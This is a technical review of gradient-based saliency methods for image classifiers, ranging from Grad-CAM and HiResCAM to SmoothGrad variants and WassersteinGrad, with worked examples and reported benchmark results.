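Draelos and Carin's case for position-wise weights rests on a short proof. If one fully connected layer receives the feature maps without pooling, the raw class score is

$$y = \sum_{i,j}\Big[\sum_k W_k(i,j)\,A_k(i,j)\Big] + b.$$

The gradient $G_k(i,j)$ is the learned weight $W_k(i,j)$, so the position-wise map at $(i,j)$ equals the bracketed term, which is the contribution of the activations at that position to the score. The map's values add up to $y - b$, and a position's value is positive exactly when its activations together raise the score. Differentiation removes the bias $b$, which is the same for every image and isn't tied to any position.

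Grad-CAM averages the learned weights of each channel before multiplying them by the feature map. These weights are constant, so averaging has no instability to reduce and only erases real differences in how the network uses different positions. Draelos and Carin are therefore right not to average the gradients in HiResCAM. If the network pools each feature map before the fully connected layer, these differences don't exist, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map.

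To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build networks in which the maps could differ. They took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, added a convolutional layer with 512 feature maps, and connected it to the class scores through one fully connected layer without pooling. They trained both networks on 7,087 images, using only image labels, and tested them on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines of objects from 20 classes.

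They first measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each method's map and the locations that the network used. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance for a class ranged from 0.63 (sofa) to 3.03 (airplane), both in the ResNet variant. For HiResCAM it was always 0 by construction, because the HiResCAM map itself is the reference for the locations used. The Grad-CAM distances therefore measure how much the two methods disagree in these networks. If the distances refer to the 6 by 6 grid that a 224 by 224 pixel input would produce, they correspond to a typical difference of 0.1 to 0.5 per position, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the upper end, the two maps would look very different.

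Grad-CAM did slightly better at outlining objects, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted region and the true outline divided by their combined area. Draelos and Carin chose the best brightness threshold separately for each method, class and network.

| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |

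The lead in the DenseNet variant is small, and HiResCAM was ahead in 9 of the 20 classes. In the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM was ahead in 13 classes, with the largest gaps for sofas (36.3% against 28.3%) and cars (34.1% against 27.8%). These results don't contradict the proof, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a faithful map would then highlight the tracks rather than the train.

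Draelos and Carin suspected that Grad-CAM covers more of an object because it spreads the highlighted area beyond what the network used. They showed crowd workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, without naming the methods. Five workers answered each of three questions about every pair, which gave 3,750 judgements from 42 people. Workers more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder in all 20, and more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, workers called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of judgements and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%.

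These judgements describe how the maps look. Picking a method by eye can mislead, since for these networks the preferred map was the one that misrepresented the calculation.

Misplaced highlights can lead people to misjudge a network. Draelos and Carin show two examples from AxialNet, a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. Both abnormalities are in the lungs, which HiResCAM highlighted. Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart instead, so a doctor reading its map might have rejected the network for relying on the wrong part of the body. Because these examples were selected, they show that averaging can cause this error but not how often it does.

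### Heads with hidden layers

Whether averaging helps or harms depends on whether the gradients change with the activations and whether they differ between positions. The next table covers raw class scores and feature maps taken after their ReLU.

| Head | Gradients change with activations | Gradients differ between positions | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, one fully connected layer (ResNet) | No | No | None |
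| Global average pooling, then hidden layers | Yes | No | None |
| One fully connected layer, no pooling | No | Yes | Loses detail, gains no stability |
| Hidden layers, no global pooling (VGG16) | Yes | Yes | Loses detail, may gain stability |

Neither side discusses the case in the second row. Pooling gives every position in a channel the same influence on the score, so the channel's gradients are all equal and jump together when a hidden unit switches. Their errors have a correlation of 1, so averaging doesn't reduce them. The same happens in a ResNet if software differentiates the class probability, because the softmax also acts after the pooling.

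Jalwana and colleagues' criticism is reasonable for the type of head in the last row, where it and Draelos and Carin's criticism can both be true. Of the four networks Jalwana and colleagues tested, only VGG16 has this type of head. They don't recommend Grad-CAM's averaging even here, since their own method uses position-wise weights, averaged over several sizes of the image.

Draelos and Carin don't claim a guarantee for heads with several layers, but a weaker one holds. If the score doesn't depend on an activation, the gradient with respect to that activation is zero whatever layers the head contains, so a position that the head can't use always gets zero in the position-wise map. The guarantee doesn't cover positions that the head does use, where the product can be far too large, like the 5.05 for a contribution of 0.05, or zero because of saturation.

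Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this with a network that couldn't use the bottom of the image. They built a version of VGG16 without the last max pooling step, which leaves a final grid of 14 by 14, and they fixed all weights from the grid's lowest nine rows to the first fully connected layer at zero. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, couldn't affect the class score. The network still reached 66.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same design with none of its weights fixed at zero.

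They made 100 test images by combining photographs so that one animal was in the visible part and another of the same class was in the blocked strip, and made another 100 with an image generator. For each saliency map, they computed the norm of the values in the blocked strip (the square root of the sum of their squares) as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. On the combined photographs, the mean was 22.7% for Grad-CAM and exactly 0 for HiResCAM. A uniformly bright map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part, but it still put substantial brightness in the strip that the network could not see.

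Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, yet they had means of 19.9% and 21.0%, so the problem doesn't come from gradients alone. Any method that gives a whole feature map one weight brightens every position where the feature is active, including positions that the head doesn't use.

HiResCAM's zero for the nine blocked grid rows also has a drawback. It made the map dark over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image had no effect on the score. The other 37% influenced the score because activations in the upper grid rows depend on pixels well below their own tiles, but upsampling assigns each activation's contribution only to its own tile. A dark area in a HiResCAM map therefore means that the head didn't use the activations at those positions, but the network may still have used the pixels there.

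Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a small untrained network with random weights, one convolutional layer, and a head with max pooling and a single linear layer. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, even with half of the linear weights set to zero. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the positive average comes from the final ReLU. The channel weights are random numbers centred on zero, so before the ReLU the map is as likely to be negative as positive at any such position, and the ReLU then removes the negative values. The theorem does show that their lower bound is the same for used and unused positions with equally bright patches, but the experiment with the trained network is better evidence about maps people would actually use.

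### Weights between the two extremes

Several methods try to keep some information about position without using the raw gradients everywhere. XGrad-CAM still gives each channel one weight, but positions with high activations count for more in the average:

$$w_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\,G_k(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)}.$$

Multiplying XGrad-CAM's weight by the feature map and summing over positions gives $\sum A_k G_k$, the same total as the position-wise map. XGrad-CAM therefore restores the covariance that Grad-CAM drops from a channel's total. But it spreads this total over the positions in proportion to their activations, regardless of where the head gave the feature most weight. In the network with the blocked strip, Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured 23.8% for XGrad-CAM, no better than Grad-CAM.

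Grad-CAM++, which Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced, uses only positive gradients and gives each its own factor $\alpha$ in the sum. Most implementations compute

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_k(i,j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(G_k(i,j)\big), \qquad \alpha_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{2 + G_k(i,j)\sum_{a,b} A_k(a,b)}.$$

The factors in Grad-CAM++ are supposed to measure the importance of each position, but *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) found that they are nearly constant. For one image and the last convolutional layer of VGG16, most lay between about 0.48 and 0.53. The distribution over 10,000 images was also centred on 0.5. With a constant factor, Grad-CAM++ reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero.

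Lerma and Lucas also object that the derivation of $\alpha$ differentiates an equation while treating $\alpha$ as a constant, although $\alpha$ depends on the activations. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$.

They also object that the denominator can come close to zero, and they observed factors as extreme as $-1.4$ million. This should do no harm if the feature maps come after a ReLU, because their activations are then never negative. Only a negative gradient can then bring the denominator near zero, and the formula discards negative gradients.

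Lerma and Lucas tested which part of Grad-CAM++ matters by darkening the parts of an image that a map marked as unimportant and comparing the class probabilities that the network then gave. On 4,219 images, the probability was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM with only positive gradients gave a factor of 1.16, so most of the improvement comes from dropping the negative gradients. When they used gradients of the probability instead of the raw score, the two factors were 1.27 and 1.25. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had earlier found that their method, Grad-CAM++, did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 PASCAL VOC images when it included negative gradients.

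A better result on such tests doesn't make the map more faithful. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM divides the raw score correctly between positions. Grad-CAM++ removes every channel with a negative class weight, so a position can look important even if the evidence there counts against the class overall. In the network with the blocked strip, 28.8% of the Grad-CAM++ map's norm lay in the strip, a larger share than with Grad-CAM.

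LayerCAM also drops negative gradients but keeps a separate weight for each position:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(G_k) \odot A_k\Big).$$

Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM gives zero to positions that the head can't use. The two methods differ where some channels count for the class and others against it, because LayerCAM leaves out the evidence against. LayerCAM was designed for locating objects and combines maps from several layers to get finer detail. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) notes that LayerCAM's maps cover a wider area than those of similar methods but break up into separate bright points, and that the shallow layers add noise. The noise fits the finding that gradients become less stable as more ReLUs lie between a layer and the class score.

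The five weightings give different results in a small example. Two channels have activations $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$ at two positions, and a single fully connected layer gives them weights $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first position contributes $4 + 1 = 5$ to the score, and the second contributes $2 - 3 = -1$.

| Method | Weights, channel 1 | Weights, channel 2 | Map before final ReLU | Displayed map |
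|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (5, −1) | (1, 0) |
| LayerCAM | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (5, 2) | (1, 0.40) |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.5 | −0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.60) |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 0 | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Grad-CAM++ with $\alpha = ½$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | (3.5, 4.5) | (0.78, 1) |

XGrad-CAM gets the total of 4 right but makes the second position look helpful. Grad-CAM++ ranks that position first, although the activations there lower the score. The weights here are constant, so noise does not cause the differences between the maps.

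### Averaging over regions

Another compromise is to average over parts of the image that belong together. Cai and Abhayaratne's Region-CAM works in three steps:

1. For several layers, add up the positive gradients of all channels at each position, which gives one gradient map per layer.
2. Combine these maps into one.
3. Group positions with similar features by clustering, and replace the values in each group with their mean.

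The clusters follow the edges of objects, so averaging within them doesn't blur the map across those edges. Averaging over a region of $n$ positions reduces independent errors by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, as it would over a feature map of that size, and discards only the differences within the region. But if a network uses just part of an object, such as a dog's ear, and the cluster covers the whole dog, the map will show the whole dog.

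This suits Region-CAM, which is meant to produce outlines for training other networks. On the PASCAL VOC validation images, it reached a mean IoU of 58.4%, compared with 45.3% for the original CAM. On ImageNet, it located the object correctly in 51.7% of images, 4.5 percentage points more than LayerCAM.

Region-CAM also doesn't multiply the gradients by the activations, which it uses only for clustering, so its map shows sensitivity rather than contribution. In a ResNet, the gradients of the raw score at the last feature map (after its ReLU) are the same at every position, so that layer's gradient map would be flat and all location information would have to come from earlier layers.

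### Two methods from 2026

Newer methods often start from the premise that Grad-CAM's maps are noisy even after averaging. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the noise to backpropagation and removes it by setting the lowest 10% of the values in a Grad-CAM map to zero. It then adds the result to a Score-CAM map, weighting each map by the class score the network gives when given only the parts of the image that the map highlights. Finally, it combines this sum with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. Each final value lies between the average of the two values and the larger one, and is closer to the larger one the more closely they agree.

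On ImageNet images with ResNet-50, keeping only what the map highlighted lowered the network's confidence by an average of 13.3% for Fusion-CAM, 20.1% for Score-CAM and 26.3% for Grad-CAM. This measure favours methods that highlight more of the image, since a map that was bright everywhere would produce no drop. Fusion-CAM also sets its weights with a similar masking procedure. The deletion test removes the highlighted pixels and gives a lower, better score when confidence falls faster. Fusion-CAM scored 19.3 on it, slightly worse than Grad-CAM's 18.2. Fusion-CAM took 4.2 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

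The denoising step contributed little to these results. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps gave an average drop of 18.0%, and removing the weakest values before adding them lowered it to 17.1%. The weighting and the pixel-by-pixel comparison accounted for most of the rest of the improvement. The denoising threshold acts on the finished map, after averaging, so it can't undo an error in a channel weight or recover differences between positions.

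Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, address unstable gradients more directly. Their method, ADAPT-CAM, reduces the weight of channels whose gradients change quickly. For each channel it adds up the squares of the gradients at all positions to get a value $E_k$. A second value, $Q_k$, measures curvature. It depends on $h$, the rate at which the sum of all gradients changes when one activation changes. ADAPT-CAM multiplies the size of $h$ at each position by the size of the activation there, and $Q_k$ is the total of these products. The channel then gets a factor of approximately

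$$\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{Q_k}{E_k}\right)^{-p}.$$

A channel's factor gets smaller as its curvature increases relative to its gradients. ADAPT-CAM recalculates $\lambda$ and $p$ for every image. It multiplies the factor by the positive gradients and by a measure of local contrast, sums the result over positions, and further reduces the influence of low-ranking channels. The final map still uses one weight per channel, so it has the same basic limitation as Grad-CAM.

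Curvature is also a poor detector of the jumps that ReLUs cause. In the running example, $h$ is zero for the raw score just before and just after the switch. Sahar and colleagues differentiate the class probability instead, so all the curvature in the late layers of their ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 comes from the softmax. The penalty is also relative, because $\lambda$ is set so that $\lambda Q_k/E_k$ is typically about 1. Some channels therefore lose influence even if all the gradients are steady.

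ADAPT-CAM nevertheless scores better than Grad-CAM. On 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, its average drop was 19.1%, compared with 41.2% for Grad-CAM++ and 54.1% for Grad-CAM. The differences were much smaller on the insertion test, which reveals the highlighted pixels first and rewards a fast rise in confidence. ADAPT-CAM scored 0.530, Score-CAM 0.523 and Grad-CAM 0.508, with standard errors of about 0.013. In a separate test on 250 images with DenseNet-121, removing the curvature term raised the average drop from 10.9% to 17.5%. The term is useful by this measure, but the result doesn't establish that it works by finding unstable gradients.

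Sahar and colleagues also report gains for two vision transformers. For ViT-B/16, the average drop fell from 30.7% with Grad-CAM to 19.2%. They say they took the patch activations from the final block's output, but the gradients there are all zero if the class score depends only on the class token. They presumably used an earlier point in the network or a different head, which could affect the comparison.

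A similar question arises for the convolutional networks in both 2026 papers. In a ResNet-50, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM should give identical maps at the last feature map, because a weighted average of equal gradients is the same as a plain one. Yet Dekdegue and colleagues report average drops of 22.5% for XGrad-CAM and 26.3% for Grad-CAM, while Sahar and colleagues report 64.9% and 54.1%. They may have taken the maps before the network's last ReLU, where some gradients are zero and others aren't, or the software implementations may have differed. Either way, a detail unrelated to the two methods' formulas separated their scores by about 4 points in one paper and about 11 in the opposite direction in the other, so small differences between methods in such tables are hard to interpret.

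## What is gained and lost by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input?

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at each position across slightly different copies of the input, whereas averaging over a feature map mixes gradients from different positions. SmoothGrad can therefore make gradients more stable without erasing the differences between positions. However, the result describes how the network behaves around an image, which may differ from how it behaves at the image itself.

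### How SmoothGrad works

Smilkov and colleagues apply the method to pixel gradients, in three steps:

1. Copy the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for this noisy copy.
3. Repeat this $n$ times and average the $n$ gradients separately for each pixel.

With $G(x)$ as the gradient at image $x$, the result is

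$$\hat G(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} G(x + \varepsilon_s), \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

For the Inception v3 image classifier, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel value range generally gave good maps, although the best level varied by image. Averaging over more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps. Using 50 copies takes 50 backward passes instead of one.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more visually coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. Training the network on noisy images also made its maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. These comparisons cover only how the maps look, so they don't establish that the maps are more faithful.

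What SmoothGrad computes is easier to pin down. Sarpong and Commey show that the average gradient over noisy inputs is exactly the gradient of a different function, the average class score over noisy inputs:

$$\tilde f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla \tilde f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The function $\tilde f_\sigma$ is a blurred version of the network. Its score at an image is a weighted mean of the original network's scores at images with slightly different pixel values. This doesn't blur the picture itself or mix neighbouring pixels of the saliency map.

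The identity holds only for signed gradients. Some versions take absolute values before averaging, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking absolute values first also prevents noise from cancelling. If a pixel's gradient is $+5$ for half of the copies and $-5$ for the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 5. Taking absolute values after averaging, only for display, avoids this problem.

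### More samples or more noise

The number of copies and the noise level do different jobs, which the head $y = a_1 + 5\max(0, a_2 - 1)$ makes visible. For simplicity, the noise here goes directly onto the activation $a_2$, whereas SmoothGrad puts it on the pixels. The gradient with respect to $a_2$ is 5 in every copy where the noise lifts $a_2$ above 1 and zero in the others, so with unlimited copies the average is

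$$5\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_2 - 1}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the area under the bell curve to the left of a point.

| Noise $\sigma$ | $a_2 = 0.90$ | $a_2 = 0.99$ | $a_2 = 1.01$ | Change from 0.99 to 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 4.21 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 2.30 | 2.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 0.04 |

Averaging over noise of 0.1 shrinks the jump from 5 to 0.40, which removes most of the overreaction that Jalwana and colleagues describe. But at $a_2 = 0.90$ the averaged gradient is 0.79, although the true gradient there is zero and would stay zero if $a_2$ rose by 0.09. Noise of 1 makes the weight almost constant, so it is almost useless for telling whether the hidden unit is on.

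Using more copies doesn't fix this, because it only brings the average closer to the value in the table. At $a_2 = 0.99$ with noise of 0.1, a single copy gives either 0 or 5, and the average of 50 copies typically differs from 2.30 by about 0.35. With 5,000 copies, that difference typically falls to 0.035, but the average still approaches 2.30 rather than the true gradient of zero.

An error of 0.35 is nearly as large as the 0.40 change that remains after smoothing. Two runs of SmoothGrad on the same input with fresh noise typically differ by about 0.50 in this example. When comparing the maps of two similar inputs, reusing the same noise draws cuts the typical error in the comparison from 0.50 to 0.19.

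Whether 2.30 is a worse answer than zero depends on the question. If $a_2$ really varies by about 0.1 from one photograph of the same scene to the next, the average is more informative than the gradient at one photograph. If the user wants to know what the network computed for this photograph, 2.30 is wrong because the hidden unit was off.

The averaged gradient also still measures sensitivity rather than contribution. At $a_2 = 1.01$, just above the threshold, the contribution is 0.05. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives 5.05 without smoothing and 2.73 with it, so smoothing removes only about half of the overstatement. At 0.99, just below the threshold, the contribution is zero but the smoothed product is 2.28, an overstatement that smoothing itself introduces.

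### What noise preserves that a channel average loses

Max pooling shows the advantage of averaging gradients over noisy copies instead of across positions. In the earlier example, a head keeps the larger of two activations and multiplies it by 3. The next table shows the same example with independent noise of 0.1 added to each activation.

| Activations | Gradient | Averaged over noise | Averaged over positions |
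|---|---|---|---|
| (2.00, 1.99) | (3, 0) | (1.58, 1.42) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (2.00, 2.01) | (0, 3) | (1.42, 1.58) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (3.00, 1.00) | (3, 0) | (3.00, 0.00) | (1.5, 1.5) |

When the two activations are nearly tied, both averages split the credit between them, so neither saliency map changes abruptly. If one activation is clearly larger, though, only the noise average gives it all the credit. Noise blurs the distinction between positions only where a small change could reverse which activation is larger.

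When a head has a single fully connected layer, its raw-score gradients are constant, so averaging them over noisy inputs doesn't change them and wastes computation.

Noise at the pixels is harder to control than noise at an activation. Essafouri and colleagues work out that a convolution turns independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ into Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ times the norm of the filter's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). For example, a filter that averages nine values cuts the standard deviation to a third, while one that subtracts three values from three others, as an edge detector might, multiplies it by about 2.4. The same pixel noise therefore smooths different units deeper in the network by different amounts. Neighbouring activations also receive overlapping noise, and every ReLU on the way shifts the average activation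 upwards, so the noisy activations are no longer centred on the original ones.

### The noise level selects what the map shows

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes smoothing in terms of frequency. It treats the network's output as a sum of waves, where frequency means how rapidly the output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how fine or coarse the patterns across the image are.

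A gradient exaggerates fast waves, because of two waves with the same height the faster one has the steeper slope. Noise does the opposite. A fast wave goes through several ups and downs within the range of the noise, so its slopes cancel in the average. For a wave of frequency $\omega$, the two effects multiply the wave's height by

$$2\pi\omega \cdot e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

The first factor is small at low frequencies and the second is small at high ones, so SmoothGrad acts as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies and suppresses the rest. The product of the two factors is largest at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$, so doubling $\sigma$ halves the frequency that the map shows most strongly.

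This can change which pixel looks important. Suppose the score is

$$\sin(2\pi x_1) + 0.1\,\sin(40\pi x_2).$$

The first pixel can slowly move the score up or down by 1. The second can move it by only 0.1, but twenty times as fast. The table lists each pixel's steepest slope after averaging over noise.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 12.57 |
| 0.01 | 6.27 | 5.71 |
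| 0.05 | 5.98 | 0.00 |

Without noise, the second pixel looks twice as important as the first. At a noise level of 0.01 the two are roughly equal, and at 0.05 the second pixel's importance has vanished. Each result is correct for the function blurred by that amount of noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that a ResNet-50's maps of the same prediction on ImageNet photographs also change markedly with the noise setting. They warn that users are tempted to adjust the setting until the map shows what they expect.

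Averaging signed gradients can also miss a pixel that affects the score. If the score is at a peak with respect to some pixel, changing that pixel either way lowers the score, but the slopes on the two sides have opposite signs and cancel. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore prefer to average squared gradients, which can't cancel, although squaring loses the sign.

The band-pass formula is sound for ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages signed gradients, but its extension to squared gradients is doubtful. For a single fast wave, the squared slope averages out at half its largest value however much noise one adds, so noise doesn't remove fast waves from a squared average as the formula implies.

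The paper proposes two remedies, both based on the squared version of SmoothGrad. The first calculates the noise level at which the filter best matches the network's own frequencies. The second, SpectralLens, averages the maps over noise levels spread evenly from 0 to 1. On the deletion test with ImageNet images, where lower is better, ordinary SmoothGrad scored 0.179, the squared version 0.157, the squared version with the calculated noise level 0.187, and SpectralLens 0.169. Calculating the noise level means the user doesn't have to choose it, and the paper reports gains from this on Food101, a collection of food photographs. On ImageNet, however, it gave a worse deletion score than the usual rule of thumb. SpectralLens replaces the choice of one noise level with a choice of how to weight them all.

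In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure how far smoothed explanations depart from the original network, a distance they call the explanation gap.

### Noisy copies that no camera would produce

A blurred function is only as informative as the scores averaged to produce it, and many of those scores come from images unlike anything in the training data. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that when SmoothGrad added noise of 20% of the valid pixel range to 1,000 ImageNet images, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside that range, and every image was affected.

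How often noise pushes a pixel outside the valid range depends on the pixel's brightness. A black pixel falls outside the range in half of all draws, because any negative noise takes it below black. A mid-grey pixel is 2.5 standard deviations from either end of the range, so noise pushes it out in only about 1% of draws.

AdaptGrad, an alternative to SmoothGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level. At the recommended setting, that level is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the valid range, divided by about 2.24, which keeps the share of noisy values outside the range below 3%. The noise is slightly stronger than SmoothGrad's for a mid-grey pixel and zero for a black or white one.

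Zhou, Wang and colleagues report that AdaptGrad's maps look cleaner, show more detail and are more concentrated. On VGG16, the sparseness score was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.542 for the plain gradient and 0.533 for SmoothGrad. The differences were similar for Inception v3 and smaller for ResNet-50. In all three networks, SmoothGrad's maps were slightly less concentrated than the raw gradients, despite looking less noisy. A sparseness score doesn't measure whether the right pixels remained, and the researchers call their measures an indirect evaluation.

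AdaptGrad also makes pixels within a saliency map harder to compare. It adds less noise to a dark pixel than to a grey one beside it. By the frequency argument, the dark pixel's saliency value then reflects fast fluctuations in the network, while the grey pixel's reflects slower ones. A pixel's brightness in the map therefore depends partly on its brightness in the photograph.

A noisy copy can be unrealistic even when all its pixel values are within the valid range. A photograph with independent noise added to each pixel at 10% of the pixel range doesn't look like a normal photograph. Integrated gradients have the same problem with their darkened images, and SmoothGrad avoids it only for networks trained on noisy images.

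NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image and averages over the resulting similar networks. The image stays realistic, but the map describes a group of networks, most of which nobody trained or uses. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, whose own method competes with NoiseGrad, consider it to require too much computation for little visual benefit.

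VarGrad uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but computes the variance of their gradients instead of the mean. In the running example with noise of 0.1, the variance is zero for the first position, whose gradient is always 1, and about 6.2 for the second at both 0.99 and 1.01. The first position supplies nearly the whole score, so the VarGrad map would be a poor guide to importance, though it is useful for showing where the gradient is unreliable.

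### When noise moves the gradient

Averaging over noisy copies works best if each pixel's gradient fluctuates around a stable value. Essafouri and colleagues argue that in weather forecasting it often doesn't, because noise shifts the bright areas of a gradient map to neighbouring places. A point-by-point average then blurs them.

The study used UNetRPP, a network that combines convolutions with attention. It takes 21 weather variables on a grid of 512 by 640 points, about 2.5 km apart, covering France and its surroundings, and predicts the same variables one hour later. Feeding its output back in gives forecasts further ahead. The network was trained on data from 2020 to 2022, and the tests used 100 episodes of heavy rain in Paris from 2023.

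The maps show how predicted rain over Paris depends on the west-to-east wind roughly 10 km up, where the jet stream flows. Essafouri and colleagues added noise to this wind variable only and measured the centre of mass of the absolute gradients and the position of the largest one.

Adding noise changed the explanation far more than the forecast. With noise of up to 40% of the variable's range, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, while the centre of mass moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid points. The location of the largest gradient moved by up to about 32 km in one-hour forecasts and 115 km in five-hour forecasts.

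These measurements are weaker evidence that gradients move than Essafouri and colleagues suggest. If the gradients at two places are nearly equal, a small change in their sizes can shift the peak from one to the other without either gradient moving. They also calculated how to rearrange the original map into the noisy one with the least movement, and found that importance had mostly gone to adjacent places. But this calculation counts every difference as movement, so it can't distinguish a gradient that moved from one that shrank while its neighbour grew. A comparison with artificial noise that changes only the gradients' sizes would have helped to separate the two.

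Max pooling is one of their main explanations for the movement, but it can't be the cause where UNetRPP shrinks its grid. There the network uses strided convolutions, which skip positions at fixed intervals regardless of the activations.

That leaves attention as the more likely cause. Essafouri and colleagues borrow a mathematical model in which the parts of an input behave like particles that attract each other and gather into clusters as they pass through the layers. Several arrangements of clusters can be nearly stable, so a little noise at the start may determine which one forms. The gradient follows the clusters, so different noise draws would shift it to different regions. The model assumes a very large number of particles and treats the layers as continuous time, so it makes the effect plausible for a real network but doesn't prove it.

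The displacement probably grows when forecasting further ahead because the gradient must pass back through the whole network once per hour of forecast. They suspect that each pass adds to the displacement, which would fit the increase from 32 to 115 km.

### Averaging positions instead of values

WassersteinGrad, their remedy, keeps the noisy copies but changes how it combines them:

1. Compute the gradient map for each of 20 noisy copies.
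2. Take absolute values and scale each map so that it adds up to 1, like a heap of sand of fixed size.
3. Find the map that one can turn into all 20 maps at the lowest total cost, where moving sand costs its amount times the square of the distance.

The result of the last step is a Wasserstein barycenter. Suppose three noisy maps each have all their importance at a single point on a line, at positions 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The ordinary average gives a third of the importance to each position, while the barycenter puts all of it at 4, because this position has the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. If the gradient is a single feature that noise has shifted, the barycenter recovers it.

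The barycenter fails if the noise switches the gradient between two separate features. If half of the maps have their gradient at position 1 and half at position 9, the ordinary average correctly shows both positions, but the barycenter puts everything at 5, where no copy had any gradient. WassersteinGrad therefore depends on the displacement being small compared with the distance between features.

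Computing the exact barycenter would take too long on a large grid, so the method computes an approximation that is slightly blurred, with $\lambda$ controlling the amount of blur. A second variant multiplies the barycenter by the gradient at the clean input, which restores the sign and sharpens the map.

Essafouri and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index. To measure faithfulness, they hid the points that a map ranked highest, from 1% to 15% of the grid, and counted how often this changed the forecast more than hiding random points did. Instability is the largest change in the rescaled map relative to the size of a small input change. The table compares SmoothGrad's one-hour results for 100 episodes with those from an experiment on the 25 rainiest episodes.

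| Method | Episodes | Gini index | Faithfulness | Instability (× 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 100 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 2.1 |
| Barycenter, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 25 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Barycenter, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Barycenter times gradient, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 25 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 3.63 |

The comparison is imperfect because the episodes differ, but the gains in stability are large. Essafouri and colleagues claim a 21-fold improvement over SmoothGrad for one-hour forecasts. Across the 25 episodes, the improvement appears to be about sixfold at their standard setting of $\lambda = 0.001$, and roughly 21-fold only at $\lambda = 0.01$.

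The barycenter is also less concentrated than SmoothGrad's map, even though the method is meant to prevent blurring. Increasing $\lambda$ makes it more stable but also more diffuse. The added stability is not necessarily an improvement, since a map that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable. Multiplying the barycenter by the gradient restores the concentration but makes it less stable than SmoothGrad's map.

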